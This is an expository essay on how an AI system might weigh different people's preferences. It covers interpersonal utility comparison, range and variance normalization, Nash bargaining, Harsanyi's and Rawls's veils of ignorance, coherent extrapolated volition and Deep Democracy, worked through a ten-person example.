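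In the example, they might decide that going from $10,000 to $1,000,000 is an equal gain for everyone. That gain adds 4.61 to anyone's utility on the original numbers, but 461 to the rich person's on the multiplied numbers. They would therefore have to divide the rich person's numbers by 100, and B would win again.

The economist Murray Rothbard objected, in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, that an ethical assumption has to mean something before anyone can adopt it. "Equal satisfaction" means nothing without a unit of satisfaction, and he thought no such unit existed. This is a fair objection to people who say they are merely assuming that everyone feels the same. It has less force against someone who says that relieving Ann's hunger and relieving Bob's should count equally, since that is a claim about how to treat them and needs no unit of feeling. But if the claim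 is about treatment, a designer who chooses other situations to count equally, or who gives one caste's hunger more weight, has made no factual mistake, and any dispute with that designer has to be about ethics.

### Do markets avoid comparison?

Trade by consent is appealing given these difficulties, because it never requires comparing one person's utility with another's. Robbins pointed out that someone who buys a loaf for sixpence compares it with the other things sixpence would buy, and nobody needs to know whether the buyer gets more satisfaction from the bread than the baker gets from the money. Likewise, when the rich person buys the other nine's consent to A, each of the ten compares two outcomes only by their own preferences.

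Total willingness to pay is different. We can add up the bids without comparing anyone's utility. But to conclude that A is the better option, we need a further premise:

1. A is worth 9,950 dollars to the rich person, and B is worth 4,389 dollars to the other nine.
2. A benefit worth one dollar to the person who gets it is equally good whoever that person is.
3. Therefore A is better.

Premise 2 compares one person's utility with another's, and none of the bids provides that comparison. Someone could drop the premise and claim only that A would win an auction, which is true but gives an AI no reason to carry out A. There may be other reasons to let the higher total win, such as its effect on people's willingness to work and save, but they would need their own defense, and they don't make the dollar a neutral measure. Robbins denied that economics could justify redistribution. He was consistent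 and wrote that "Equilibrium is just equilibrium," meaning that economics couldn't justify market outcomes either.

Adding up bids avoids Sen's result by violating Arrow's second condition. A bid measures a person's preference between A and B against a third thing, money, so the ranking of A and B depends on how much money people have and what else they could do with it.

Money is also only one possible measure. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, count utilities as comparable when some change in the world, described without reference to anyone's preferences, adds exactly one unit to everybody's utility. They make no claim about how anyone feels. A dollar would pass this test if it added the same utility to everyone, rich or poor. With logarithmic utility, a dollar adds less the richer someone is, but a 1 percent increase in wealth adds about 0.01 to everyone's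 utility. Measured that way, A is worth about 1 percent of the rich person's wealth, and B is worth about 5 percent of each poor person's. Added over the nine poor people, that makes 45 percent, so B is worth far more.

A wins when the unit is dollars, and B wins when it is percentages. Caradonna and Raines conclude that when several units would work, the planner can't choose between them from preferences alone and needs a further economic or ethical reason. They add that money is sometimes not one of the units that would work. In their example, three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2 and spend 20, 50 and 80 percent of their income, respectively, on the first of two goods. A government can tax either good and would raise the same revenue from each.

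| Unit of loss | Total loss from taxing the first good | Total loss from taxing the second |
|---|---|---|
| Money, at fixed reference prices | 1.55 | 1.31 |
| Proportional change in consumption | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The richest household buys most of the first good, and its losses count for more in money, so the money measure favors taxing the second good. The proportional measure favors taxing the first. Caradonna and Raines show that the money figures in this case could not be based on any common unit. They also note that Paul Samuelson, who helped develop such measures, called adding them up across people a "perversion".

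### The utility monster

People who think one person's utility can really be compared with another's also face a hard case. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from anything it receives than other people lose by giving it up. An AI that added up gains and counted everyone's equally would have to sacrifice nearly everything to the monster.

Suppose the rich person in the example is a utility monster who feels everything 100 times as strongly as the others. Then the multiplied numbers are correct, and the equal-weight sum favors A. If the AI could also redistribute the group's 1,090,000 dollars, the sum would be highest when each person's money was proportional to their sensitivity. The rich person would get 1,000,000 dollars and each of the others 10,000, which is what they have now. If all ten were equally sensitive, each would get 109,000.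 The market's Negishi weights therefore match an equal count of felt gains only if the rich person is 100 times as sensitive as the others.

One response is that a utility monster is impossible. On Hausman's rule, moving from their worst outcome to their best counts the same for everyone, so nobody can have a hundred times more at stake than others. But this also rules out judgments that people make all the time. List gives the example of a cook who drops Marmite pâté from the menu because one guest finds it revolting and another would miss it only slightly. The cook judges that the first guest has more at stake, and the utility monster is an extreme case of the same kind of difference.

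Maximin protects the nine poor people because the monster's extra sensitivity gives it no claim while they are worse off. But it does this by disregarding the size of gains, so it would also rule out any change that left the worst-off person a cent poorer, even if the change transformed everyone else's lives.

Others accept the conclusion and say that if the monster's gains really were that large, they would deserve that much weight. This view is at least consistent, and people who hold it can still be very suspicious of anyone who claims to be a monster, such as the man from the higher caste, who stood to benefit from the claim.

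### What a model of the mind could settle

An AI that could model people's minds in detail would know far more than Robbins thought anyone could. List goes further and assumes more evidence than anyone expects to have. He supposes that we know everyone's preferences over gambles completely, and that we can measure a signal, such as activity in some part of the brain, that is stronger whenever a person gains more from a switch between options. Even then, we can compare different people's gains only by assuming that the same signal means the same gain in everyone. He argues that no amount of data removes the need for this assumption.

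How much that matters depends on what the AI finds. If it discovered how brains produce pleasure, and the mechanism was the same in everyone, rejecting the assumption would be about as unreasonable as insisting that "Gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part" rather than "rabbit". The caste claim would then be very hard to defend, and a real utility monster would be detectable. If the mechanisms differed greatly between people, the assumption would be much less secure. List treats as a separate possibility that there is no fact about whose feelings are stronger, in which case better models couldn't find one.

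Even a complete account of pleasure wouldn't settle whether the AI should compare pleasure or satisfied preferences, which can differ, as when someone knowingly chooses a hard and unhappy career. Nor would it show that a larger gain deserves priority. Robbins also argued that even if economists could prove that a policy raised total satisfaction, they would need a separate argument that anyone ought to adopt it. Two designers could learn from a perfect model that the rich person does feel everything 100 times as strongly, agree on every fact about all ten people, and still choose different actions for the AI. One adds up felt gains and has the AI carry out A, while the other puts the worst-off first and has it carry out B.

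## Putting everyone on the same scale

Designers who can't measure how one person's utility compares with another's can still normalize the utility functions, rescaling them all by the same rule so that the AI can add them. The simplest version, range normalization, is Hausman's rule of giving each person's worst option a 0 and their best option a 1. Multiplying the rich person's numbers by 100 then has no effect, because the rule divides by the distance between best and worst, which also grows 100 times.

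When A and B are the only options, the rich person gives A a 1 and B a 0, and each poor person does the reverse. B wins by nine to one. With two options, range normalization is majority voting, so B would still win if A saved the rich person's life and B saved each of the others a minute.

### Options nobody wants

Suppose the AI could also carry out option C, which would lower the rich person's utility by one unit and affect nobody else. On the logarithmic curve, that is equivalent to losing 63 percent of one's wealth. The rich person's utilities are now −1 for C, 0 for B and 0.01 for A, so the step from B to A covers 0.01/1.01 of the range, or about 0.01. Adding C, which nobody wants, cuts the weight given to the rich person's preference for A over B by 99 percent.

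Option D would instead leave each poor person one unit worse off and not affect the rich person. With D as an option, the step from A to B covers only 0.05/1.05 of each poor person's range, or a total of 0.43 across all nine.

| Available options | Rich person's stake in A | Nine poor people's stake in B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 9 | B |
| A, B, C | 0.01 | 9 | B |
| A, B, D | 1 | 0.43 | A |
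| A, B, C, D | 0.01 | 0.43 | B |

Adding D is enough to reverse the decision, so whoever writes the list could get A chosen by including an option that would be disastrous for the poor and that no one intends to carry out.

But ignoring unavailable options altogether would be a mistake. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* borrows an example about five children from the economist David Pearce. Under one plan, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the scale covers only these two plans, the plan with the extra toys wins by four to one. If it also covers outcomes in which each of the other children dies, an extra toy takes up only a tiny part of their scales, and the plan with the cure wins.

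The same work proves that summing normalized utilities is the only rule that meets its conditions, in two versions. One version rescales utilities to the options on the menu, so adding D can change the ranking of A and B. The other rescales them to everything possible in the setting, so the ranking can depend on preferences about options that nobody can choose today.

Rescaling to the menu can also give an AI circular preferences. Ann likes the beach best, then the mountains, then the city. Bob's order is mountains, city, beach, and Carol's is city, beach, mountains. If an assistant compares two destinations at a time, the beach beats the mountains, the mountains beat the city, and the city beats the beach, each by two to one. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, show that every rule that rescales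 to the menu can produce such cycles. They prefer to rescale across all the choices an agent might ever face, though they admit that this is much harder in practice.

With a fixed set of possibilities, normalization can favor a different option than willingness to pay does, even in an ordinary market. In an example from *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, a monopolist sells to equal numbers of students and adults. It can charge everyone $30, or charge students $20 and adults $35. Surplus is how much more people are willing to pay than they actually pay. On the normalized scale, 0 means a price so high that nobody buys, and 1 means a price of zero, which is the cost of production here.

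| | Everyone pays $30 | Separate prices |
|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| Adults' surplus | $80,000 | $61,250 |
| Total surplus | $82,500 | $71,250 |
| Students' normalized utility | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Adults' normalized utility | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Total normalized utility | 0.39 | 0.50 |

The single price scores higher in dollars because adults are willing to spend more, but separate prices score higher on the normalized scale because students lose a larger part of what they could have gained. If students made up less than about 29 percent of the customers, the single price would score higher on both measures.

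### Why the weights come out equal

Economists use the name relative utilitarianism for range normalization followed by a plain sum. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved that it is the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. Their main change was to replace the requirement that the overall ranking ignore how strongly people feel with the requirement that redundant options make no difference. An option is redundant if there is a gamble over the other options that everyone finds exactly as good. For example, a plan to toss a coin between A and B is redundant if A and B are already options. They also required that the rule treat people alike, that a person's support for an option not count against it, and that the ranking respond continuously to changes in preferences.

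Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler proof from slightly different conditions. It starts from Harsanyi's weighted sum, with everyone's utility already on the scale from 0 to 1:

1. The trade-off between Ann and Bob depends only on what Ann and Bob prefer. Ann can't gain weight because few others share her views.
2. If people change their minds only about redundant options, the trade-offs stay the same. When there are enough options, this implies that a person's weight can't depend on their preferences at all, so a planner can't discount Ann for having bad taste.
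3. Swapping two people's preferences changes nothing. The weights must therefore be equal.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, get the same result by adding one condition to Harsanyi's. The planner must be indifferent between two options if Ann and Bob have equally strong, opposing preferences and everyone else is indifferent. Karni and Weymark measure the strength of a preference by how many percentage points of chance a person would move from their best outcome to their worst to get the option they prefer. Everyone, rich or poor, has 100 points to move. With A, B and C available, the rich person finds B as good as a 99 percent chance of A and a 1 percent chance of C, so their preference for A over B has a strength of one point.

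Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they aren't, and like Robbins they regard that as an ethical assumption. Hausman took the same 0-to-1 scale as a literal measure of how well people's preferences are satisfied. The scale is easier to defend as an ethical rule, because it can be fair even to people whose feelings differ. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) extends the approach to people who disagree about probabilities, a case Harsanyi's theorem excludes. The AI averages their beliefs and adds up their normalized utilities.

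None of these proofs tells a designer whether D belongs on the list.

### Equal say

Range normalization uses only the two ends of a person's scale. MacAskill and colleagues show how this can go wrong with the example of Sophie, who is unsure which moral theory is true. She gives 99 percent credence to a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1 percent to a theory that classes every act as right or wrong, and every lie as wrong. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. After normalization, the lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, while saving her family is a tiny fraction of the utilitarian scale, so Sophie must tell the truth. If the two theories were two users of an AI, the user who classed every act as right or wrong would dominate nearly every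 decision.

MacAskill and colleagues favor variance normalization, which divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how far those utilities typically lie from their average. They offer two arguments that this gives each person an equal say.

The geometric argument treats a utility function as a point with one coordinate per option. The utility functions of people who are indifferent between all options lie on a straight line. These people have no influence, so distance from the line can measure influence. Ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so it supports normalizing by standard deviation. But if distance means the largest difference on any one coordinate, the same argument supports range normalization.

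MacAskill and colleagues' other argument comes from voting. If we know nothing about what the other voters want, variance normalization is the only method under which a little extra voting weight brings everyone the same expected benefit. If we count only how often the extra weight changes the result, and not how much it helps, the argument instead favors a rule based on the average gap between two random options. They conclude only tentatively that variance normalization is best. The voting argument seems the better of the two, because people want influence for what it gets them, while nothing about influence itself favors one kind of distance over another.

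Variance normalization has its own weakness, because its result depends on how many times each option is listed. With A, B and D available, A wins by 2.12 to 0.93. If A and B each come in twenty versions that differ only in the date on the paperwork, B wins by 2.81 to 2.00. Such copies don't affect range normalization. MacAskill and colleagues would weight options by fixed prior probabilities, which could prevent this problem, but someone would have to choose the probabilities.

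### Prices in utility

*Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes most of these methods in a common form. Each method corresponds to a switch between two situations. We divide a person's utility function by the amount of utility they would give up to make the switch.

| Method | The person pays to move from | to |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An enemy making every decision | Making every decision |
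| Mean-max | A random choice | Making every decision |
| Min-mean | An enemy making every decision | A random choice |
| Mean difference | The worse of two random outcomes | The better one |
| Mutual worth bargaining | The default outcome | Making every decision |

The "enemy" is someone who wants the exact opposite of whatever the person wants. Variance normalization doesn't fit the pattern because it depends on squared utilities. A designer choosing between range normalization and mean-max is deciding how much a person's worst outcome should affect their weight. Range normalization uses it directly, while mean-max includes it only as part of the average. But MacAskill and colleagues reject mean-max and min-mean because both methods treat mirror-image preferences differently. Someone with a few terrible options and many good ones gets a different amount of influence from someone with a few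 excellent options and many bad ones.

Armstrong measures "willingness to pay" in utility, not money. The rich person would give up 0.01 units of utility to get A, not 9,950 dollars. A commenter on Armstrong's post explains that giving up utility means putting up with something unpleasant outside the decision to get a better result inside it. Each person's amount is in their own arbitrary units, so the AI uses it only to set the size of that person's unit. A person who becomes ten times richer would bid more dollars for the same gain in utility but would have no more influence under this method.

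### Mild preferences and exaggerated ones

These methods keep a utility monster from dominating, but they also give someone who would barely notice any of the outcomes the same weight as someone who would be in agony under half of them.

Range and variance normalization also treat broad interests differently from narrow ones. Suppose an AI has to decide 100 separate yes-or-no questions. Ann cares about only one, while Bob cares about all 100 equally. Under range normalization, each question is worth a hundredth of Bob's scale, so it takes 100 people like Bob to balance Ann on her question. Under variance normalization it takes ten, because Bob's wins and losses partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of his total is only ten times that of a single question.

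People can't gain influence by multiplying all their ratings, but they can still lie about how they rate the options between their best and worst. With A, B and D available, an honest poor person rates B at 1, A at 0.95 and D at 0. If one of the nine claims that A is as bad as D, the nine's total stake in B rises from 0.43 to 1.38, and B beats A. Armstrong accepts that his framework rewards lying and regards this as unavoidable in bargaining. An AI that inferred preferences from behavior would be harder to fool, though people who knew about the rule could change their behavior too.

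In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposed a related rule for a powerful AI. The AI would learn a model of every person, show these simulated people possible futures, and average their ratings, each between 0 and 1. Hibbard compared this to "one person, one vote" and argued that an AI that couldn't combine people's values would have to make one person a dictator. Dead people would stay in the average with a rating of 0, because removing them would reward the AI for the deaths of people who are hard to please. Hibbard adjusted the average so that raising a low rating counts for more than raising a high one.

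Limiting answers to between 0 and 1 caps everyone's influence without making it equal. Someone whose answers run from 0.4 to 0.6 has a fifth of the influence of someone who uses the whole scale. Unlike range normalization, Hibbard's rule therefore lets mild preferences count for less, but it also favors people who tend to give extreme answers.

### Bargaining without a common unit

Adding up normalized utilities can leave someone worse off than having no agreement. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives an example in which two parties each choose between two actions. If each does whatever suits it best, both get a utility of 0. Another pair of actions gives one party −1 and the other 3. Both parties' utilities have the same variance and the same range across the four possible outcomes, so normalizing by either doesn't change their relative weights, and the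 sum favors the outcome with −1 and 3. The party that gets −1 would rather have no agreement and get 0. This matters more for an AI that needs everyone's consent than for one that has the authority to impose a fair decision.

Nash bargaining, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, leaves everyone at least as well off as they would be if the bargain failed, a baseline called the disagreement point. It chooses the outcome, which may be a gamble, with the largest product of everyone's gains over that point. Multiplying the rich person's utility by 100 multiplies the product by 100 for every outcome, so the choice stays the same and the AI needs no common unit of utility.

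Suppose that nobody gains anything if the ten people fail to agree, and that the AI may choose A with probability q and B otherwise. The rich person's expected gain is 0.01q, and each poor person's is 0.05(1 − q). The AI maximizes

0.01q × [0.05(1 − q)]⁹.

Taking logarithms turns this into ln q + 9 ln(1 − q) plus a constant. At the maximum the slope is zero, so 1/q = 9/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.1. The gains of 0.01 and 0.05 affect only the constant, so they don't change q. Each person in effect gets a tenth of the chance to decide.

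To weight the bargain by wealth, we raise each person's gain to a power proportional to their wealth, using 100 for the rich person and 1 for each of the nine others. The AI then maximizes 100 ln q + 9 ln(1 − q). Setting the slope to zero gives 100/q = 9/(1 − q), so q = 100/109, or about 0.92, which is the rich person's chance of winning a lottery that gives everyone one ticket per dollar.

Treutlein lists four conditions that a bargaining solution should meet. Nobody ends up worse off than at the disagreement point, nobody could gain more without someone else losing, rescaling a utility function doesn't change the outcome, and neither does swapping people's names. Weighting people by wealth violates the last condition. Even with equal weights, more than one solution meets all four. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives everyone the same fraction of their maximum possible gain, which here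 means choosing A with probability 0.5, however many people want B.

Nash's rule also conflicts with Harsanyi's assumptions. The product is zero under both A and B, because each leaves someone with no gain. A gamble between them gives everyone some expected gain, so the AI prefers it to either one. An AI that maximizes expected utility could never do that, because a gamble is never worth more than its best outcome. If A wins the lottery, the nine poor people still get nothing.

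Even with equal weights, wealth can affect the bargain through the disagreement point. Suppose the rich person can afford a private AI that would achieve A with probability 0.8 if the talks failed, and that otherwise nothing would happen. The rich person's gain from a deal is then 0.01(q − 0.8). The AI maximizes ln(q − 0.8) + 9 ln(1 − q), so 1/(q − 0.8) = 9/(1 − q) and q = 0.82. The rich person keeps the 0.8 and gets a tenth of the remaining 0.2.

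A threat can work even better. Suppose the rich person can ensure that, if talks fail, the outcome is D, in which each poor person loses one unit. Each poor person's gain from a deal is then 1 + 0.05(1 − q), which barely falls as q rises, while the rich person's gain grows in proportion to q. The product of everyone's gains is therefore largest at q = 1.

| If the talks fail | Probability of A with equal weights |
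|---|---|
| Nobody gains anything | 0.10 |
| The rich person gets A with probability 0.8 | 0.82 |
| Each poor person loses one unit | 1 |

A designer who wants equal standing therefore has to choose the disagreement point as well as the weights. If the AI sets that point at what each person could do alone, it starts from the existing distribution of wealth and power.

### What people choose

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer the proposal with the largest sum of benefits or the one with the largest product, called the Nash product. They asked American adults to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals that affected three equally large groups. Depending on the version, the proposals cut waiting times, travel times or costs, or added years of life. In one case, one proposal saved the groups $1, $101 and $101 on a medical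 visit, while another saved each group $51. The first has the larger sum, 203 against 153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201.

When the two rules disagreed, most responses favored the proposal with the larger Nash product. Without charts, 116 of 216 responses matched the product and 37 matched the sum. With a chart that showed each proposal's total as an area, 165 matched the product and 26 matched the sum, even though Moore and colleagues had designed that chart to represent the sum. The results without charts are less reliable. When both rules agreed on the right proposal, only 56 of 132 responses chose it, not far above the third expected from guessing. The charts raised this to 97.

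GPT-4, a language model from 2023, favored the Nash product even more strongly than people did. But when both rules gave the same proposal from this set, GPT-4 usually chose it no more often than it would by chance, so it probably wasn't following either rule. When Moore and colleagues also applied the two rules to existing datasets, the rules gave different results in 1,521 of 98,694 cases from a collection of moral dilemmas and in 89 of 12,600 from a survey about self-driving cars.

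The experiment shows that people dislike a compromise that leaves one group with almost nothing. It doesn't show that they reject adding up utilities, because the proposals listed dollars, days, minutes and years, not utilities. As Moore and colleagues point out, maximizing a product is the same as maximizing a sum of logarithms. Someone who adds up utilities would also choose 51 dollars each if they thought raising a group's savings from 1 dollar to 51 mattered more than twice as much as raising them from 51 to 101.

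## What equal standing means and why it is claimed

Someone who says that an AI should serve everyone equally could mean that everyone should have the same weight in a sum, as in range normalization, or that everyone should have the power to refuse, as in Nash bargaining. They could also mean equal votes or equal purchasing power.

With equal weights, the AI measures everyone's utility on a common scale and gives each person's a weight of 1. With equal votes, each person picks an option and the most popular one wins. With equal purchasing power, everyone gets the same budget and bids for what they want. If everyone must agree, the AI has to find a proposal that nobody would refuse.

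For the ten people who disagree about A and B, the first three rules all choose B. They make different choices if A matters more to the one person who wants it. In the table below, B still adds 0.05 to the utility of each of the other nine. In the equal-budgets column, the ten people divide their 1,090,000 dollars evenly before they bid. In the last column, they reach a Nash bargain without payments, and nobody gains anything if they fail to agree.

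| Gain from A to the one person who wants it | Equal weights | Equal votes | Equal budgets | Everyone's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | B | B | B | A with probability 0.1 |
| 0.5 | A | B | B | A with probability 0.1 |
| 1 | A | B | A | A with probability 0.1 |

When the gain is 0.5, A adds slightly more total utility than B, but nine out of ten people still vote for B. B also wins when people bid with equal budgets, because each remaining dollar is worth more to a bidder as the budget runs down. The one person who prefers A would pay at most 42,888 dollars, and the other nine would together pay 47,844. When the gain is 1, that person's bid rises to 68,901 dollars and A wins. Under the Nash bargain, A's chance stays at one in ten because it doesn't depend on the size of the gain.

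An argument for one of these kinds of equality may therefore do nothing for the other three.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

Harsanyi's argument for equal weights asks what a person would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whose life they were about to lead:

1. A fair choice is one that a person would make for their own benefit without knowing who they will be.
2. Someone in that position should treat every identity as equally likely.
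3. They should then choose the option with the highest expected utility.

Behind the veil, A offers a one-in-ten chance of gaining 0.01 in utility, an expected gain of 0.001, while B offers a nine-in-ten chance of gaining 0.05, an expected gain of 0.045. An option's expected utility is the average of everyone's utilities, so the chooser in effect gives everyone the same weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this chooser as risk-neutral, meaning neutral about gambles in utility, since the logarithmic curve already reflects any dislike of gambling with money.

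The philosopher John Rawls used a veil of ignorance too, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but he rejected the second step. The people behind his veil don't know their chances of ending up in any position. Rawls thought that assuming equal odds from this ignorance was too flimsy a basis for a decision that would shape their whole lives, and that they would protect themselves against the worst position instead. Suppose a policy would make nine of the ten people 22 percent richer and cost one poor person 78 percent of their wealth. Average utility rises by about 0.03, so Harsanyi's chooser accepts the policy. Rawls's chooser refuses because someone would end up with about 2,200 dollars. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that a person who always guarded against the worst outcome could never cross a street.

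Harsanyi's reply is a good argument against maximin, but it doesn't show that the odds should be equal. Suppose the chooser will become the owner of a randomly selected dollar instead of a randomly selected person. The chance of being the rich person is then 1,000,000 in 1,090,000, and A wins by 0.0092 to 0.0041. With these odds, the same three steps produce wealth weighting. The second step therefore assumes that people count equally, and someone who doubts this has no reason to accept that step.

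### Undeserved wealth and unchosen power

Another argument is that wealth depends heavily on the country, family and talents a person was born with, which nobody deserves. If something undeserved shouldn't decide how much a person's preferences count, then wealth shouldn't decide it. Rawls claimed that nobody deserves these things, calling the distribution of talents and starting points arbitrary from a moral point of view.

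Nozick objected that people can be entitled to things they don't deserve. Nobody deserves to be born with two working eyes, but that doesn't give anyone else a claim to one of them. The argument also applies only to wealth that comes from luck. If one of two equally lucky surgeons is richer because she worked more weekends, the argument gives no reason to count them equally.

The argument for equal standing doesn't depend on the claim about luck. Democracies forbid people to buy votes even with honestly earned money, because owning money fairly doesn't entitle them to buy whatever they want with it. The case against letting money decide is much stronger for an AI that sets a country's water policy than for one that books private vacations. The first resembles a government, and people who dislike its decisions can't take their business elsewhere, as they could with an ordinary purchase.

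One argument for equal standing rests on an AI's power over people. If people can't escape its decisions, its rules should be justifiable to each of them. Telling poor people that they count for less because they own less gives them no reason to accept those rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that an AI's standards should rest on grounds that no affected person could reasonably reject, and that an AI with power over people should also be legitimate.

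But someone who favors markets could instead tell the nine poor people that letting money count encourages production and will eventually leave them better off. If that is true, it gives them a reason to accept wealth weighting. The argument from power therefore rules out treating the rich as more important, but not wealth weighting that benefits everyone.

### Taking away a reason to fight

The remaining argument appeals to self-interest. If the people who build a powerful AI get extra influence over it, every group has a reason to build it first and to stop the others. Counting everyone equally, no matter who builds the AI, gives groups less reason to fight over it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) listed reducing this conflict as one of the main aims of his proposal, and added that AI programmers are ordinary people who don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else.

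Yudkowsky tested the idea by asking what advice he would give to al-Qaeda terrorists who were programming a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. It would be useless for him to tell them to adopt his values, or for them to tell him to adopt theirs. The best advice each side could hope the other would follow is to take everyone into account, so he concluded that he should follow it himself. He also imagined a man called Dennis who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. An adviser might like to be in Dennis's place, but Yudkowsky would delete the adviser's own name from any advice before reading it, and no one else has a reason to recommend Dennis.

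The argument is weaker for people who expect to win. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, object that powerful parties get no more from rules giving everyone an equal say than parties with no alternatives do, so the powerful may refuse to cooperate. Suppose the rich person has an 80 percent chance of seizing control of the AI and getting A. An equal bargain gives that person only a 10 percent chance of A. Fighting is the better choice unless it would destroy more than seven-eighths of A's value.

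Shulman and Bostrom think the obvious remedy, giving people influence in proportion to their bargaining power, comes perilously close to "might makes right". It would also not help anyone who wanted to protect the vulnerable. The argument from self-interest works best early on, while nobody knows who is likely to win. The rich person might then have only a 10 percent chance of winning, and a fight that caused any destruction would be worse than the equal bargain.

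### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so a helpful friend would give him box B. The proposal extends this to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would act where those wishes agreed and leave other matters open.

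Yudkowsky's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, illustrates the limits with two examples. Nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent it. People would probably keep disagreeing about pizza toppings, so the AI should let them choose their own. The original essay also required less agreement for the AI to rule out one bad future than to steer everyone into one particular good one.

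The proposal was meant only as a starting point. A constitution, a legislature or something else could replace the AI if humanity's extrapolated wishes favored it. Yudkowsky considered starting with a system that followed each person's wishes separately, which a collective system could later become. He rejected it because nobody would have the authority to change how the separate wishes interact, so it could never become a collective system.

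In the later account, everyone should be counted because this is a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on because it stands out as the obvious one. Alice might want the AI to follow only her extrapolated wishes, and Bob might want it to follow only his, but neither can give Carol, Dennis and Evelyn a good reason to favor one of them, especially before anyone knows what the AI would conclude.

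Yudkowsky gives a share to every living person. This includes everyone who could support or oppose the project, as well as small children and uncontacted tribes, who can do neither. He includes them because they will live in the future that the AI creates, because their relatives might object if they were left out, and because ignoring them would make the builders "jerks". The dead and animals get no share of their own, though the living could decide to give them one. He expects that vegans could protect animals even as a small minority, because few other people would care much about being allowed to harm animals.

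These reasons don't all support drawing the line in the same place. Animals can't withdraw their support, but neither can infants, and animals will live in the future too. Yudkowsky argues separately against including animals, for example because their extrapolated wishes might be very strange. But a line drawn to avoid conflict will include only the people who can cause trouble and those they care about, while a line based on fairness might include others.

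Counting everyone does not guarantee a good result. Yudkowsky worried that 80 percent of humanity might turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation, and might vote to exclude the other 20 percent. In 2004 he refused to prevent this with a bill of rights. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and that deciding the outcome in advance would amount to the programmers taking over. The most he would allow was a "Last Judge" who could look at the result and switch the AI off, but not edit it.

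His later account suggests a stronger check:

1. The AI works out what everyone would want.
2. It works out what the contributors to the project would want, weighted by their contributions, and they approve or reject the first result as a whole.
3. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power.
4. The contributors vote on the new result, and if they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

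The contributors can't rewrite anything, so their veto over humanity's future gives them much less than control. But Yudkowsky's example of a contributor is someone who funds the work, so under this scheme money could buy a larger share of that veto.

### Deep Democracy

In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John (2025) addresses people who want a powerful AI to pursue their own values but can't make it do so, think it would be wrong, or fear that everyone would race to do the same. He suggests that they support Deep Democracy, a process "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function". An ordinary election mostly records which option people like best, while Deep Democracy would also respond to how much they care about it. A 51 percent majority would not get everything, and people with unusual values would still have a place in the future.

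John also argues that this protects everyone against moral error. Suppose there are 100 moral views, only one is right, and the future it recommends is vastly better than the others. A randomly chosen dictator has a 1 percent chance of holding the right view and a 99 percent chance of missing nearly all the value. If the holders of each view control 1 percent of the resources, the world is certain to get some of what matters most. If value grows in proportion to resources, the expected value is the same either way, so the argument appeals mainly to people who want to avoid risk. It is stronger if the first resources devoted to the right view add the most value, or if people with different views can trade to get more of what they each care about.

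The proposal doesn't yet specify a rule. John mentions bargaining theory and quadratic voting, in which each extra vote on a question costs more than the last, as attempts to capture the same ideal. He also says that this ideal is basically the same as an enlightened form of preference utilitarianism, the view that one should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible overall. But adding up gains and bargaining can lead to different choices, as they do when A adds 1 to one person's utility. (Defenders of markets would add that trade already responds to how much people care.)

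It is also hard to see how everybody's values could have a place in the future when some are direct opposites. If one person wants a forest left alone and another wants it gone, they might each get half. But if one person wants no animal anywhere to suffer and another wants some animals to suffer, only one of them can get what they want.

### Agreement in place of a sum

Contractualists in AI ask which rules people could agree on despite their different values, rather than trying to find the right weights. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, describe a contract as an agreement that people enter freely because each expects to do better than with their best alternative. They think its main attraction is that it prevents domination, in which one party imposes its view on the others.

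Having everyone negotiate every decision would take far too long, so Levine and colleagues propose faster approximations. For new and important questions, people might actually negotiate, perhaps in a citizens' assembly. For others, the AI could simulate the negotiation, and for routine cases it could follow rules that people have already agreed on.

In some test cases, following rules takes less computation than simulating a negotiation but gives the wrong answer. For example, a rule forbids interfering with other people's property without permission, but breaking it would benefit everyone involved, including the owner, who can't be reached. An AI that only follows rules leaves the property alone, while one that simulates a negotiation can work out that the owner would agree. In the easy cases, the benefit is small and goes only to the rule breaker, so both methods give the same answer and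 the simulation wastes computation.

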